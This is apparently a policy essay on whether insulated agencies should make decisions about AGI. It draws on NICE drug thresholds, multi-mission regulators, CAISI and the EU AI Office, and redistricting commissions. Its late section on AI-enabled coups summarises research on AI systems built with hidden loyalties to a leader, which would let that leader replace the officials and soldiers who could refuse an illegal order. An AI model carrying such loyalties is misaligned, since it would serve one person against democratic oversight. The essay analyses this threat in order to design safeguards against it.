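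Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which medicines are worth their cost to the National Health Service (NHS). It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of perfect health or an equivalent mix of longer and better life. For about 20 years, a medicine typically had to cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 for each QALY it added. The range is now £25,000 to £35,000, and NICE estimates that it will recommend three to five more medicines a year as a result, according to OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*.

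This threshold also affects patients who will never take the new medicines. Suppose a drug costs the NHS £32 million and adds 1,000 QALYs, or £32,000 per QALY. NICE would normally have rejected it before but can now accept it. If the money comes from other care that produces a QALY for every £16,000, other patients lose 2,000 QALYs. Unlike the patients who gain, they probably never find out that they were affected.

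Until 2026 only NICE's board could change the threshold, and ministers had no legal power to tell it to, as The Pharmacist's *Ministers to be granted power to set NICE cost thresholds* explains. The government changed this because it considers the threshold, which determines how much of the health budget should go to new treatments, a matter of public policy. The health department's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) calls it "a decision for the elected government". Ministers may now set the figure for NICE's main appraisals of medicines, but NICE keeps control of its other methods and still judges each medicine itself. In central banking terms, NICE has lost some goal independence but kept its instrument independence.

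Many people who answered the government's consultation disliked the change. Of those who explained their answer to the first question, 40% were worried about political interference. Among respondents representing businesses, 89% supported applying the new power to all NICE guidance on health spending. Drug companies can expect to sell more when the threshold rises, so they have more reason to lobby a minister who controls it. The government also removed NICE's duty to consult on changes that follow from a minister's direction, although 76% of respondents opposed this. Voters can punish a bad decision more easily when elected politicians make it, but only if they hear about it.

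Several things make delegation tolerable in these cases. The bodies pursue a narrow aim, health, and have a common measure of it, even if people argue about the measure. They apply the same published rules to every case. Elected politicians have settled the most important limits, such as the ban on selling organs or the size of the medicines budget. Most healthy people can also judge the rules without knowing whether they will one day need a liver or an expensive drug. This matters because a patient who dies on the waiting list cannot be compensated, yet people may still accept a body's decision if it follows a rule they had reason to support beforehand.

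Decisions about access to AGI share some of these features in special cases. If a legislature reserved part of the available computing time for medical research, a panel could rank projects by expected health benefit, much as NICE ranks medicines. But no measure like the QALY exists for comparing requests from a hospital, a bank, a school and a film studio. Many people also already know whether they are gaining or losing. For example, a start-up that cannot get access knows that it is losing to a rival that can.

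Early access to AGI can also help a company gain further advantages, whereas a transplant does not help a patient get another organ. A company that gets AGI first can use its profits to buy more computing time, and perhaps to lobby for favourable access rules. An authority that chose the company would then be shifting political power as well as money, which Tucker forbids. The examples of organs and medicines therefore support letting an insulated body apply criteria for access, but not letting it choose the goals those criteria serve.

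### Can taxes and shareholding correct the result?

Defenders of delegation can reply, as defenders of central banks do, that elected politicians can tax the winners and pay the losers. In the law firm example, a $100 million tax on whoever received the $400 million would fund the missing $25,000 for each junior lawyer, and nobody would be worse off than before.

This works only if the government can identify the people AI has harmed. That would be easy if firms had dismissed 4,000 lawyers, but the payroll study suggests that employers have adjusted mostly by not hiring. Someone who applied for a junior post that a firm decided not to fill cannot prove that AI was the reason, and economists with millions of records do not yet agree on whether AI caused the drop in hiring. A benefit for all young people would remove the need for proof, but it would cost more and give too little to the people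 hit hardest.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) suggests spreading the gains through ownership as well. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, he proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, with shares open to people, funds and governments around the world. He compares this with an American national project using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates that the coefficient for world share ownership is about 0.90 to 0.92. A project in which all Americans had equal stakes and foreigners had none would score 0.96, because Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people. Taxes on the companies and their shareholders would spread the gains further.

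The result of the comparison is different within the United States. Bostrom assumes, optimistically by his own account, that a national project would give every American the same stake. But the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of public shares, so under his model most Americans would depend heavily on taxes for their part of the gains. Congress answers to Americans and may reasonably care about how the gains are divided among them as well as between countries.

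Bostrom also wants governments to reassure investors by promising not to nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes. He would make these promises hard to break, for example by putting them in treaties and placing data centres in several countries. This sensibly addresses the investors' commitment problem, which is like the one faced by owners of pipes and cables, but it makes taxation a less reliable answer to the objection about distribution. Bostrom would still allow ordinary taxes, and he does not say when a tax becomes confiscatory. If a company that cost investors $200 billion to build earned $500 billion a year from AGI, voters might consider a 70% tax fair while shareholders considered it confiscatory. A legislature would need to settle the tax before making the promise, because afterwards it might no longer be free to.

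A more optimistic version of the reply is that AGI might create so much wealth that even a tiny share would be enough for anyone. Bostrom considers this possible but does not rely on it. He points out that the wealth may not appear, and that people also care about their position relative to others. Bargaining power is also relative, so a worker whose income doubles may still have less say at work if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job.

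Taxes and shareholding can therefore make more deployment decisions acceptable, provided elected politicians arrange them in advance. But they do not give an insulated body a reason to choose one firm over another, because taxing the winner does not compensate a rival that had to close.

### Companies already make these choices

The other reply is that denying an insulated body control over access does not give that control to voters. Without a law, companies decide who gets access and at what price. OpenAI's managers chose Daybreak's members and Google's managers chose Argon's prices, and voters cannot remove any of them. In Bostrom's model, the company would decide what to sell, to whom and at what price, within limits set by government. An authority that had to publish its criteria, give reasons and answer to a court would be more accountable than these companies.

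The reply is right that there is no neutral default, because a legislature that does nothing has in effect chosen to let companies distribute access, and voters can hold it responsible for that. But a public authority's refusal is more restrictive than a company's. A developer whom OpenAI turns away can try Google, which offers a comparable model, whereas no supplier may lawfully serve a developer whom the authority has refused. This difference would disappear if one company had AGI and no rival was close, and the case for public control over access would then be much stronger.

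Even then, the company's lack of accountability would be a reason for elected politicians, not another unelected group, to write the rules on access. If the legislature decided, for example, that hospitals and water companies should receive defensive cyber tools before anyone else, an insulated body could check which applicants qualified and whether the developer had treated them equally. It would be better placed to do this than a company that also wanted to sell to the applicants' rivals.

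## Can one agency both promote AGI and keep it safe?

Governments want AGI to be safe, but they also want their own companies to build it first, and some have given both aims to the same body. In October 2026 President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force assigned to keep the United States ahead in advanced AI and to recommend how to respond to its dangers. If a body like this became an AGI authority that voters could not remove, its two aims would make that protection from voters harder to justify.

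Suppose a law requires an AGI authority to keep American companies ahead and to prevent catastrophes, and a company wants to release a new model. Waiting six months would let the authority finish its tests, but a Chinese rival might catch up. Whatever the authority decides, it is choosing how much safety to trade for advantage, the kind of choice Tucker reserves for elected politicians. The authority also becomes harder to judge by its results, because it can excuse a failure at either duty by pointing to the other.

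### Effort goes where it shows

Two goals can also distort how an agency uses its staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics fear that teachers would then spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and clear writing, which are harder to measure. Rewards therefore affect which tasks people work on, as well as how hard they work.

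Suppose an agency has 100 experts to divide between promoting AI and making it safe. Each task's output is the square root of the number of experts working on it, so each extra expert adds less than the one before. The agency's head wants credit from politicians and future employers. They easily notice new data centres and rising investment, but a catastrophe that didn't happen is hard to see, so a unit of safety earns only half as much credit as a unit of promotion. The head will move experts between the tasks until an extra expert would earn the same credit on either.

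| Credit per unit of promotion | Credit per unit of safety | Experts on promotion | Experts on safety | Safety result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 1 | ½ | 80 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 2 | ½ | 94 | 6 | 2.4 |

In the last row, nobody has reduced the reward for safety. It suffers only because promotion has become more rewarding.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when an important part of a job cannot be measured, it can be best to pay a fixed wage rather than reward measured results. An employer can also give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. This supports having a separate safety agency. Its staff might still get little credit for their work, but they would have no duty to promote AGI that could lead them to neglect safety. However, this part of the model leaves out any benefit of having the same people do both tasks, such as learning things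 from one that help with the other.

The legal scholar Eric Biber makes a similar argument about government. According to the abstract reprinted in Turtle Talk's *Eric Biber (Boalt) on the Dysfunctions of Multiple-Goal Agencies*, agencies systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure and conflict with more measurable ones. He adds that new technology could make some of these goals easier to measure, but an agency's history and its staff's professional outlook often hinder this.

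The theory predicts that a combined agency will neglect whichever goal is harder to see, which is sometimes promotion rather than safety. After an accident, everyone can see the victims, but nobody can identify the patients who died because a regulator delayed a useful medical model. An agency that fears a scandal may then be too cautious, so a legislature cannot assume that a combined agency will always favour industry.

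### When nobody knows what the agency is trying to do

The officials in Alesina and Tabellini's model work hard to look talented, but outsiders can judge talent only from tasks that an official seriously attempted. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole 1993) explains how expectations about an official's mission can therefore be self-fulfilling. If employers expect an official to concentrate on one task, they look at the results of that task, so the official has little reason to work on anything else. An AGI agency whose officials were expected to concentrate on promoting AGI could neglect safety, even if its statute gave both aims equal weight.

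Tirole also describes a "fuzzy" mission, in which the official concentrates on one of two tasks but outsiders don't know which. Suppose that half of all officials are talented. Talented officials succeed at their chosen task 80% of the time and the others 40% of the time, while everyone succeeds at the neglected task 20% of the time. If outsiders know which task the official chose, success at it raises their estimate of the chance that the official is talented to 67%, and failure lowers it to 25%, a difference of 42 percentage points. If they think the two tasks are equally likely to have been chosen, the difference averages only about 30 points, so the official has less to gain from working hard.

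Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) develop this argument formally in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*. They find that multiple missions weaken officials' incentives, especially when outsiders are unsure which missions an agency is pursuing, and conclude that agencies with multiple missions receive less autonomy. On this reasoning, a legislature that makes one agency responsible for both promotion and safety should keep closer control over it, and insulating the agency would weaken that control.

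Officials who share a profession can have a clearer sense of mission, but that mission may not be the one the legislature wanted. Tirole notes that Federal Trade Commission staff emphasise the legal side of a case when lawyers handle it and the economic side when economists do. Engineers running an AGI agency may similarly put most of their effort into work that other engineers admire.

### Tucker's limits on multiple missions

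Tucker's rules, which Money and Banking reprints, allow an insulated agency to have several missions only if the missions are intrinsically connected, each meets his conditions for delegation, including a commitment problem, and combining them would bring materially better results. Each mission must have its own objectives, constraints and decision-making committee. Most members of each committee must serve on no other, while a minority serve on all of them. The committees must keep one another fully informed.

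The rule about membership is meant to stop officials from favouring their most prominent mission. Tucker's example is the Federal Reserve under Alan Greenspan. If the same people set interest rates and supervised banks, they could focus mostly on interest rates, which everyone watches.

Promoting AGI fails Tucker's rules even if it is closely connected with safety. Citizens disagree about whether anyone should build AGI, and promotion requires large choices about which companies and regions to support. It is also unclear what commitment problem an insulated promoter would solve, since politicians already have strong reasons to favour investment and a national lead. Under the rules, a legislature could more easily give one agency both model testing and short emergency stops, because both tasks serve the same purpose and the second depends on the first.

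### Three agencies that had two missions

In 1954 Congress asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. The commission separated its regulatory staff from its promotional staff in 1961, but the same five commissioners still ran both, which Tucker's rule on membership would forbid. By the early 1970s critics were accusing the commission of weak standards for radiation and reactor safety. After the oil embargo of 1973, politicians also wanted one agency to lead research on all kinds of energy. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and most of the rest to an energy research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

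The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard, and critics accused the agency of being too close to the airlines. In October Congress removed the duty to promote air commerce and made safety the highest priority. The change was limited, because the FAA still had a legal duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The legislators who negotiated the final bill said they wanted to correct a public perception of conflict and were not requiring the agency to change its organisation or functions.

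The third agency, the Minerals Management Service, was created in 1982. It leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and regulated drilling safety. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency to be split up the following month, and by October 2011 separate bodies handled leasing, revenue and safety. President Obama's commission on the spill concluded that raising revenue had become the old agency's dominant objective.

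### Did separation improve safety?

These histories show that politicians often blame combined missions after a disaster, but they are only weak evidence that separating the missions prevents another. Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. A presidential commission found that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the new regulator. Many of the NRC's first staff had come from the AEC and kept their old working habits under the new statute.

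Flying in the United States became much safer after 1996. A joint government and airline industry safety programme reports that the risk of death on commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. But the programme relied on close cooperation with industry, so it is hard to credit the improvement to separating promotion from safety regulation. The FAA also remained close to the companies it oversaw. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

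The results for offshore drilling were also disappointing. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that restructuring at the new safety bureau had not addressed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. Christopher Carrigan, a political scientist, doubts in his 2017 book *Structured to Fail?* that conflicting missions explain what went wrong before the spill. The old agency already kept revenue collection largely apart from offshore regulation, and elected politicians had wanted more drilling. If he is right, the agency was doing what those politicians wanted, and a separate safety bureau answering to them might have behaved much the same.

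In *Structuring Regulators*, Carrigan and Poole (2015) reviewed research on a wider range of agencies. They report that multiple missions can confuse an agency's goals and reduce employees' motivation, but can also help it share information and avoid duplicating work. They also find that performance depends on more than formal structure. For example, putting two divisions in different cities can separate them in practice, and shared procedures can reconnect them. This evidence suggests that a legislature should treat separation as a way to clarify responsibility and not rely on it alone to improve safety.

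### Clayton's two examples

The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a federal response, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Under its charter, the force is to address threats while preventing regulation that could stifle innovation and competition, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Asianet Newsable. Officials expect it to leave managing the risks mainly to industry, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The charter also calls for ways to strengthen the government's response to hacks and other incidents under its existing powers.

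Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. In a television interview a few days before his appointment, he defended pursuing both aims together. When aviation came to America, he said, "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time." He added that the SEC had done the same with capital formation and investor protection when he led it.

Clayton is right that safety can help an industry grow. In the 1920s, aviation companies asked for federal safety rules, partly because many people were afraid to fly. AI companies may also sell more if customers trust their products. But the aims of promotion and safety diverge when the people at risk are not the customers. Someone afraid of flying can take the train, but someone who has never used an AI model could still die in a pandemic that the model helped to cause. A company may also profit from being early to market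 while others bear most of the harm from an accident. Clayton's history also leaves out that Congress removed promotion from the Federal Aviation Administration's mission in 1996, after federal aviation authorities had been responsible for both aims for 70 years.

His second example, the SEC, is one Tucker used as a warning. The agency's statutory aims are to protect investors, keep markets fair, orderly and efficient, and help companies raise capital, but the statute sets no weights for them. In a lecture in October 2018, Tucker observed that the Trump administration had appointed a chair who planned to shift the emphasis to raising capital. He did not name the chair, but Jay Clayton held the post from May 2017 to December 2020, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The same article reports that under Clayton the SEC brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions and returned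 over $3 billion to investors, so it did not abandon their protection. But if a new chair could change the balance between the SEC's aims, Congress had left an important part of the agency's policy to its leaders.

The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), so it is not an insulated body. Voters who dislike how it balances the aims know whom to blame. However, Hindustan Times reports that a government agency could take over its functions after the 120 days. If Congress insulated that agency and kept both aims in its mandate, the agency's leaders could decide how to balance them without answering to anyone voters could remove.

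### Bodies that already test models

Two existing bodies that test AI models are also meant both to promote AI and to keep it safe. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his founding statement, he directed it to evaluate and enhance American innovation while ensuring that AI systems meet national security standards. CAISI tests models for dangers such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with the models' developers. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

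These duties can conflict even though CAISI has no power to block a model. If it found that an American model could help terrorists make a pathogen, publishing the result might encourage other countries to restrict the model. The centre would then have a reason to withhold the result or understate the danger, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had. Testing is the task that best suits an insulated body, but only if the testers have no stake in the result.

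The European Commission established the EU AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024. The Office's tasks under that decision include developing ways to evaluate general-purpose AI models and helping to investigate possible breaches of the rules. They also include supporting the faster development and use of trustworthy AI that contributes to Europe's competitiveness and growth. The Office has more power than CAISI because the EU's AI Act makes it responsible for enforcing obligations on developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine developers who don't meet them.

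At its launch the Office had separate units for safety, regulation and innovation, but one head oversaw them all, much as the AEC's commissioners had done. The Office is part of a Commission department and takes direction from the EU commissioners. The European Parliament can dismiss them only as a group, so voters have less control over the Office than Americans have over the Force. This makes the failure to rank the Office's aims more serious. The word "trustworthy" limits the conflict, since the Office has no duty to promote unsafe systems, but it doesn't define how much safety is enough when a stricter test would delay a European company.

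### What two agencies would leave to politicians

Defenders of a combined agency can argue that safety officials need to know how companies build the most capable models, and that officials who help companies build them will learn this first. Separate agencies may duplicate expensive tests or keep information from each other. Lee (2019) warns that giving each agency one core mission can leave gaps between their responsibilities that can lead to crises. For example, an AI promotion agency might help pay for a data centre that neither it nor the safety agency had inspected, because each assumed the other had. Two agencies might also block each other until a foreign company had overtaken domestic ones.

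Separate agencies can still share knowledge, however. When Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, it gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own research office, and the NRC could still commission work from the laboratories that had gone to the energy agency. A law could likewise require an AI promotion agency to tell the safety regulator everything it learns about dangerous capabilities. Different people could still decide whether a model is safe enough and whether the country is far enough ahead.

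Disagreement between agencies can also be useful. Tirole argues that officials who each speak for one interest may produce more information about a policy than officials who must weigh every interest. If a single agency decides to release a model, legislators may never learn that half of its staff objected. Two agencies would have to make their cases to someone else, and each would have a reason to expose the weaknesses in the other's case.

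Suppose the promotion agency estimates that a six-month delay would cost the economy $30 billion and halve the country's lead. The safety agency estimates that the same delay would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000. Both estimates may be right, but neither agency is responsible for deciding whether the reduction in risk justifies the delay. If the law gave the safety agency the final decision without setting an acceptable level of risk, the agency would still be making the trade-off, but with no reason to consider the harm to the economy or the country's lead. Separating the agencies works as intended only if elected politicians set the acceptable level of risk beforehand or settle the dispute themselves.

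Congress has had to return to this question for nuclear power, fifty years after it separated safety from promotion. By the 2020s many legislators in both parties thought the NRC had become too slow and cautious. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy. Elected politicians were again adjusting the balance between safety and promotion, but they left the NRC to decide what "unnecessarily" meant.

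## Does politicians' self-interest justify taking AGI decisions out of their hands?

Majone and Tucker leave big choices about values and power to elected politicians, largely because voters can remove politicians who choose badly. That reason is much weaker when the choice affects whether voters can remove them.

Drawing electoral districts is the standard example. Suppose a state has ten districts and two equally popular parties, and party A draws the map. It can crowd its opponents into three districts, where it gets only 15% of the vote, and win the other seven with 65% each. It then has 70% of the seats with half the votes, and it keeps all seven unless its support falls by 15 percentage points. Drawing a map to favour a party is called gerrymandering.

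Drawing an electoral map shifts political power and requires choosing between values, since a map that keeps towns together may leave few close contests. The task therefore fails the fifth delegation test, which rules out delegating big political choices. Yet many democracies give it to commissions that politicians cannot direct, so either those commissions are illegitimate or the test needs an exception.

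### Ely's referee

John Hart Ely, an American constitutional lawyer, gave a reason for such an exception in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He thought unelected judges should strike down an elected legislature's laws when the political process breaks down, but should not replace the legislature's values with their own. The process breaks down when people in office block the channels through which voters could replace them, or when a majority systematically disadvantages a minority. Ely compared the judge to a referee, who penalises cheating but doesn't intervene just because the wrong team has scored. *The Elysian Foundations of Election Law* (2011) traces his theory to a footnote in a Supreme Court case, *United States v. Carolene Products*, and says the theory permanently reshaped debates about judicial review.

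Tennessee shows why he did not expect politicians to fix every fault themselves. By 1962 the state had not redrawn its legislative districts for six decades, although many people had moved to the cities. Rural legislators would have lost seats under a new map, and there were too few legislators from the cities to outvote them.

According to Dorf (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Tribe first objected that Ely's approach depends on value judgements as controversial as those he wanted judges to avoid, and the philosopher Ronald Dworkin developed the objection further. Judges must decide what a fair election requires before they can enforce it, and people disagree about that. Doerfler and Moyn (2022) add that courts have a poor record of keeping the channels of political change open, and that one cannot separate ideas about democracy from ideology.

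These critics are right that nobody can protect the democratic process without taking a view of what it should be. But the politicians who would otherwise decide must also take such a view, and they have an interest in keeping their seats. The case for taking the decision from them therefore depends on whether somebody else would decide better in practice.

Britain has had permanent boundary commissions since 1944, but Parliament could reject their maps until it gave up that power in 2020. In 1969 the Labour government had its own MPs vote down new boundaries under which the party would probably have lost seats. Labour fought the next election on the old boundaries and lost.

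### Do commissions draw fairer maps?

In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not decide claims of partisan gerrymandering, so Ely's remedy is no longer available for those claims. An article from the Harvard Kennedy School presents independent state commissions as one of the remaining solutions. These commissions let citizens who hold no public office draw electoral districts, because politicians often care most about being re-elected.

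In *Redistricting Reforms Reduce Gerrymandering by Constraining Partisan Actors*, McCartan, Kenny and colleagues (2026) compared congressional maps from the 2010 and 2020 redistricting rounds. They recorded 14 features of each state's procedure, such as who draws the first map and who can veto it. They treated each procedure as a game in which both parties seek the map that favours them most, and calculated a score, running from 0 to about 4, for how much leeway a party would have if it controlled every elected office involved.

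Some states changed their redistricting procedures between the two rounds, and McCartan and colleagues checked whether those states' maps changed more than the maps of similar states that kept their procedures. Because a party can also win extra seats when its voters happen to live in the right places, they compared every real map with a sample of maps that a computer drew without any information about parties.

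Michigan's reform lowered the state's score from nearly 4 to 0. A change of this size is estimated to bring a state's map about 0.6 seats closer to the neutral maps (plausible range 0.06 to 1.2). This is a large effect, because gerrymandering usually gains a party less than one or two seats per state. The share of competitive seats rises from 25% to an estimated 43% (plausible range 28% to 58%). The same method showed no effect on presidential votes, which redistricting should not affect. However, there were not enough data to check whether the two groups of states had followed similar trends before 2010.

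The design of the commission also matters. Michigan selects its commissioners partly by lottery, gives no party a veto, and lets courts review the map. New York's commission only proposes a map, which partisan politicians can reject. After the 2020 census its members could not agree, so the legislature adopted its own map. The state's highest court struck that map down and had a special master draw another. McCartan and colleagues expect Michigan's design to reduce bias more than New York's if every state adopted it, but warn that this estimate goes well beyond their data.

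Wang and Sippy, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, studied all fifty states from 2021 to 2024 and likewise found less bias where commissions had the final say and courts could review their work. The evidence on competition is less consistent. Nelson (2023), in *Independent Redistricting Commissions Are Associated with More Competitive Elections*, found that House elections from 1982 to 2018 were closer under independent commissions, but other studies have found little or no effect.

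Commissions do not remove the disagreement about values. According to Democracy Docket's *Do Redistricting Reforms Lead to Fair Maps?*, Colorado's commission drew a map that was fairer than the previous one by some measures and more skewed toward Republicans by others. A court had imposed the previous map, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether commissions do better than politicians. But somebody still had to decide which kind of fairness mattered most, as Tribe and Dworkin would have expected.

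### How California set its commission aside

In 2025 Texas Republicans redrew their state's congressional districts at President Trump's urging, hoping to gain five seats. The Texas legislature could do this without asking voters. California's Democrats wanted to redraw their state's districts to favor their own party, but they needed the voters' permission because Californians had given the power to draw these districts to an independent commission in 2010 (Texas Public Radio, *California voters OK new congressional lines, boosting Democrats ahead of midterms*, 2025).

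Governor Gavin Newsom and the legislature put the question to voters as Proposition 50. The California Attorney General's *Official Title and Summary* told voters that the measure would replace the commission's map with the legislature's through 2030. The commission would resume drawing the districts in 2031. The California Secretary of State (2026) reports that 64.4% voted in favour. A federal court upheld the new map by two votes to one, and the Supreme Court declined to block it.

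Californians elected nine Republicans to the House in 2024. Under the new map, only four seats were solidly Republican, according to ratings in the Los Angeles Times' *2026 election results* (2026). Democrats dominated the contested races in November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California Democrats crush GOP opponents in first test of new district maps* (2026) reports that consultants disagree about whether Democrats would have won those seats without the new map.

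Proposition 50 had several of the features Tucker asks for in an override: it was lawful, public and temporary, it left the commission in existence, and voters knew which politicians were responsible. Yet the party that expected to benefit controlled the legislature that drew the map. Shortly before the vote, polls showed more than 90% of Democrats in favour and more than 90% of Republicans against. A referendum prevents incumbents from acting alone, but it does little to protect a minority when most voters share the incumbents' interest. Arnold Schwarzenegger, who had campaigned for the commission as governor, argued that it made no sense to fight Trump by becoming him, according to Associated Press' *California voters approve new US House map to boost Democrats in 2026* (2025).

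Virginia's Democrats tried something similar and failed. In April 2026, 51.7% of voters approved an amendment that would have let the legislature redraw the state's districts, but the Virginia Supreme Court voided the result 4–3. Virginia's constitution requires an election between the legislature's first approval of an amendment and the final steps. Shore Daily News' *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down Redistricting Referendum* reports that legislators first approved this amendment after early voting in that election had begun. The dissenting judges thought the majority had stretched the word "election" to include early voting. Whichever side was right, the rule is sensible because it lets voters replace the legislators who want an override before it takes effect.

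Californians still supported their redistricting commission in principle. They set it aside because Texas had no such restraint, much as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because its competitors had not made one. A governing party could likewise justify overriding an AGI authority by pointing to a rival that was breaking the rules, and its supporters might sincerely agree. If the authority's job were to protect the opposition, letting the governing party override it with only its own votes would defeat that purpose.

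### Fewer people who can refuse

AGI could give incumbents a much greater advantage than a favourable map. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that leaders who want to seize or keep power illegally have always needed help from many people. They need soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of these people may refuse. If AI systems could do this work, a head of government who controlled the best systems would need far fewer willing people.

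South Korea shows how much refusal can matter. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, but legislators got inside and voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later gave some of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

An illegal order could become much more likely to succeed if it needed fewer people to carry it out. Suppose the order fails if any of them refuses, and each person independently has a 5% chance of refusing. If it needs 100 people, the chance that they all obey is about 0.6%. If it needs only ten, the chance is about 60%. In reality, one refusal may not be enough to stop the order, and people are more likely to refuse when others do. But a leader who needs fewer people can also choose them more carefully.

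Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about three possibilities: AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. This is a forecast about future systems. Today's AI cannot replace an army or a civil service, and a leader who tried to replace them might face courts, regional governments and rivals with AI of their own. Still, it would be too late to write the safeguards once a leader no longer needed anyone's consent.

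### Three temptations with different remedies

Politicians can have other bad reasons for a decision about AI. Suppose a model fails a safety test a month before an election. One president releases it anyway, to keep share prices high until polling day. Another releases it because its developer paid for the president's campaign. A third keeps it from the public but gives it to party strategists and the police unit that investigates the opposition.

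A president who worries about share prices is being short-sighted. A body whose members serve long terms could resist that temptation by applying a safety limit already set in law. Contribution limits, disclosure, and a rule that nobody who has taken a company's money may decide its case would deal more directly with a donor's influence. Moving the decision to an insulated body would help less if its members hoped to work for the same company later.

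The third president is trying to avoid losing power. In time inconsistency, by contrast, a government may want exactly what its voters want. In the other two cases, voters who find out about short-sightedness or favours to donors can punish it at the next election. But they can't rely on an election to correct a decision that makes the election unfair, so someone outside the governing party must be able to block such a decision beforehand.

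### Which decisions does the conflict cover?

A conflict of interest disqualifies politicians only from the decisions it affects. California's voters took district maps away from their legislators but let them keep setting taxes, although tax cuts can also win votes. The hope of winning votes also makes politicians reluctant to give up redistribution, but if that hope were enough to disqualify them, elected governments would have few decisions left to make.

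| Decision | What the governing party could gain | Could voters correct it at the next election? |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI to watch or investigate political opponents | A weaker opposition | Not reliably, because the opposition may be unable to compete |
| Using AI to run an election | Influence over who votes or how officials count the votes | No |
| Giving political parties access to a new model | A head start in campaigning | Only if they learn of it in time |
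| Choosing the acceptable level of risk | Popularity with people who want fast progress | Yes, unless a catastrophe comes first |
| Choosing which industries get access first | Votes from the favoured industries | Yes, though rivals may have closed |

The conflict is direct and hard to correct in the first three rows. In the last two, politicians may still choose badly, but their wish to please voters is part of how democracy is supposed to work.

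Defenders of wider delegation can reply that control over a general-purpose system can't be divided by use. A president who controlled the training of the leading model could have engineers build in a hidden loyalty, and that model might later do every job in the table. This is a good reason to let outsiders inspect how developers train a model and who can change it. But inspectors can look for hidden loyalties without deciding how much risk the country should accept for a medical advance, so the danger doesn't justify excluding the president from that decision.

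### Would a veto be enough?

Even a serious conflict of interest shows only that politicians shouldn't decide alone. A law could require a judge's approval before the government used AI to investigate a politician, as many countries do for wiretaps. It could require opposition members of a legislative committee to agree before the government used a model in connection with an election. It could also give every party that met a published threshold access to the same models on the same day. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves recommend giving several institutions access to powerful systems so that each can check the others.

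In the United States, these arrangements may also be more reliable than an independent agency if, as Thomas argues, the president can dismiss the agency's heads at will, because judges and opposition legislators don't depend on the president to keep their jobs.

Defenders of full delegation can point to New York, where politicians' vetoes weakened the redistricting commission. But a state must have an electoral map, so vetoing one passes the decision to someone else. A government can usually do without an AI investigation of its opponents. If a judge refuses to allow one, the investigation doesn't happen, which is the outcome the law is meant to protect.

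Vetoes work badly when doing nothing also helps one side. Suppose foreign hackers attack the voter registration system and AI could repair it before polling day. If the opposition expects the damage to keep the governing party's supporters from voting, it has a reason to block the repair. It is better in this case for an independent electoral commission to operate the system under rules that all parties agreed to earlier. Politicians' self-interest is therefore a reason for full delegation mainly when somebody has to act and every party would gain from influencing how they do it.

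Disclosure is less drastic than a veto or delegation, and it could deter smaller abuses, such as giving party strategists early access to a model, because a leader who still has to win an election has reason to fear exposure. If the law required the government to send records of its uses of AI to opposition legislators within days, they could object before the abuse grew. Defenders of delegation can rightly point out that disclosure won't stop a coup by a leader who no longer needs public support.

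### Officials have interests too

Members of an insulated body may want prestige, a larger budget or a job with a company they regulate, and a president may have chosen them for their party loyalty. Moving AGI decisions from politicians to such a body could therefore replace one conflict of interest with another.

The defender answers that officials can have less at stake in a particular decision than politicians do, and that the law can reduce their stake further. California's redistricting commission has five Democrats, five Republicans and four members from neither party, and a map needs at least three votes from each group. The state chooses the first eight members by lot, and those eight choose the other six. Commissioners cannot run for office in California for ten years afterwards, so they have little to gain from drawing themselves a safe seat.

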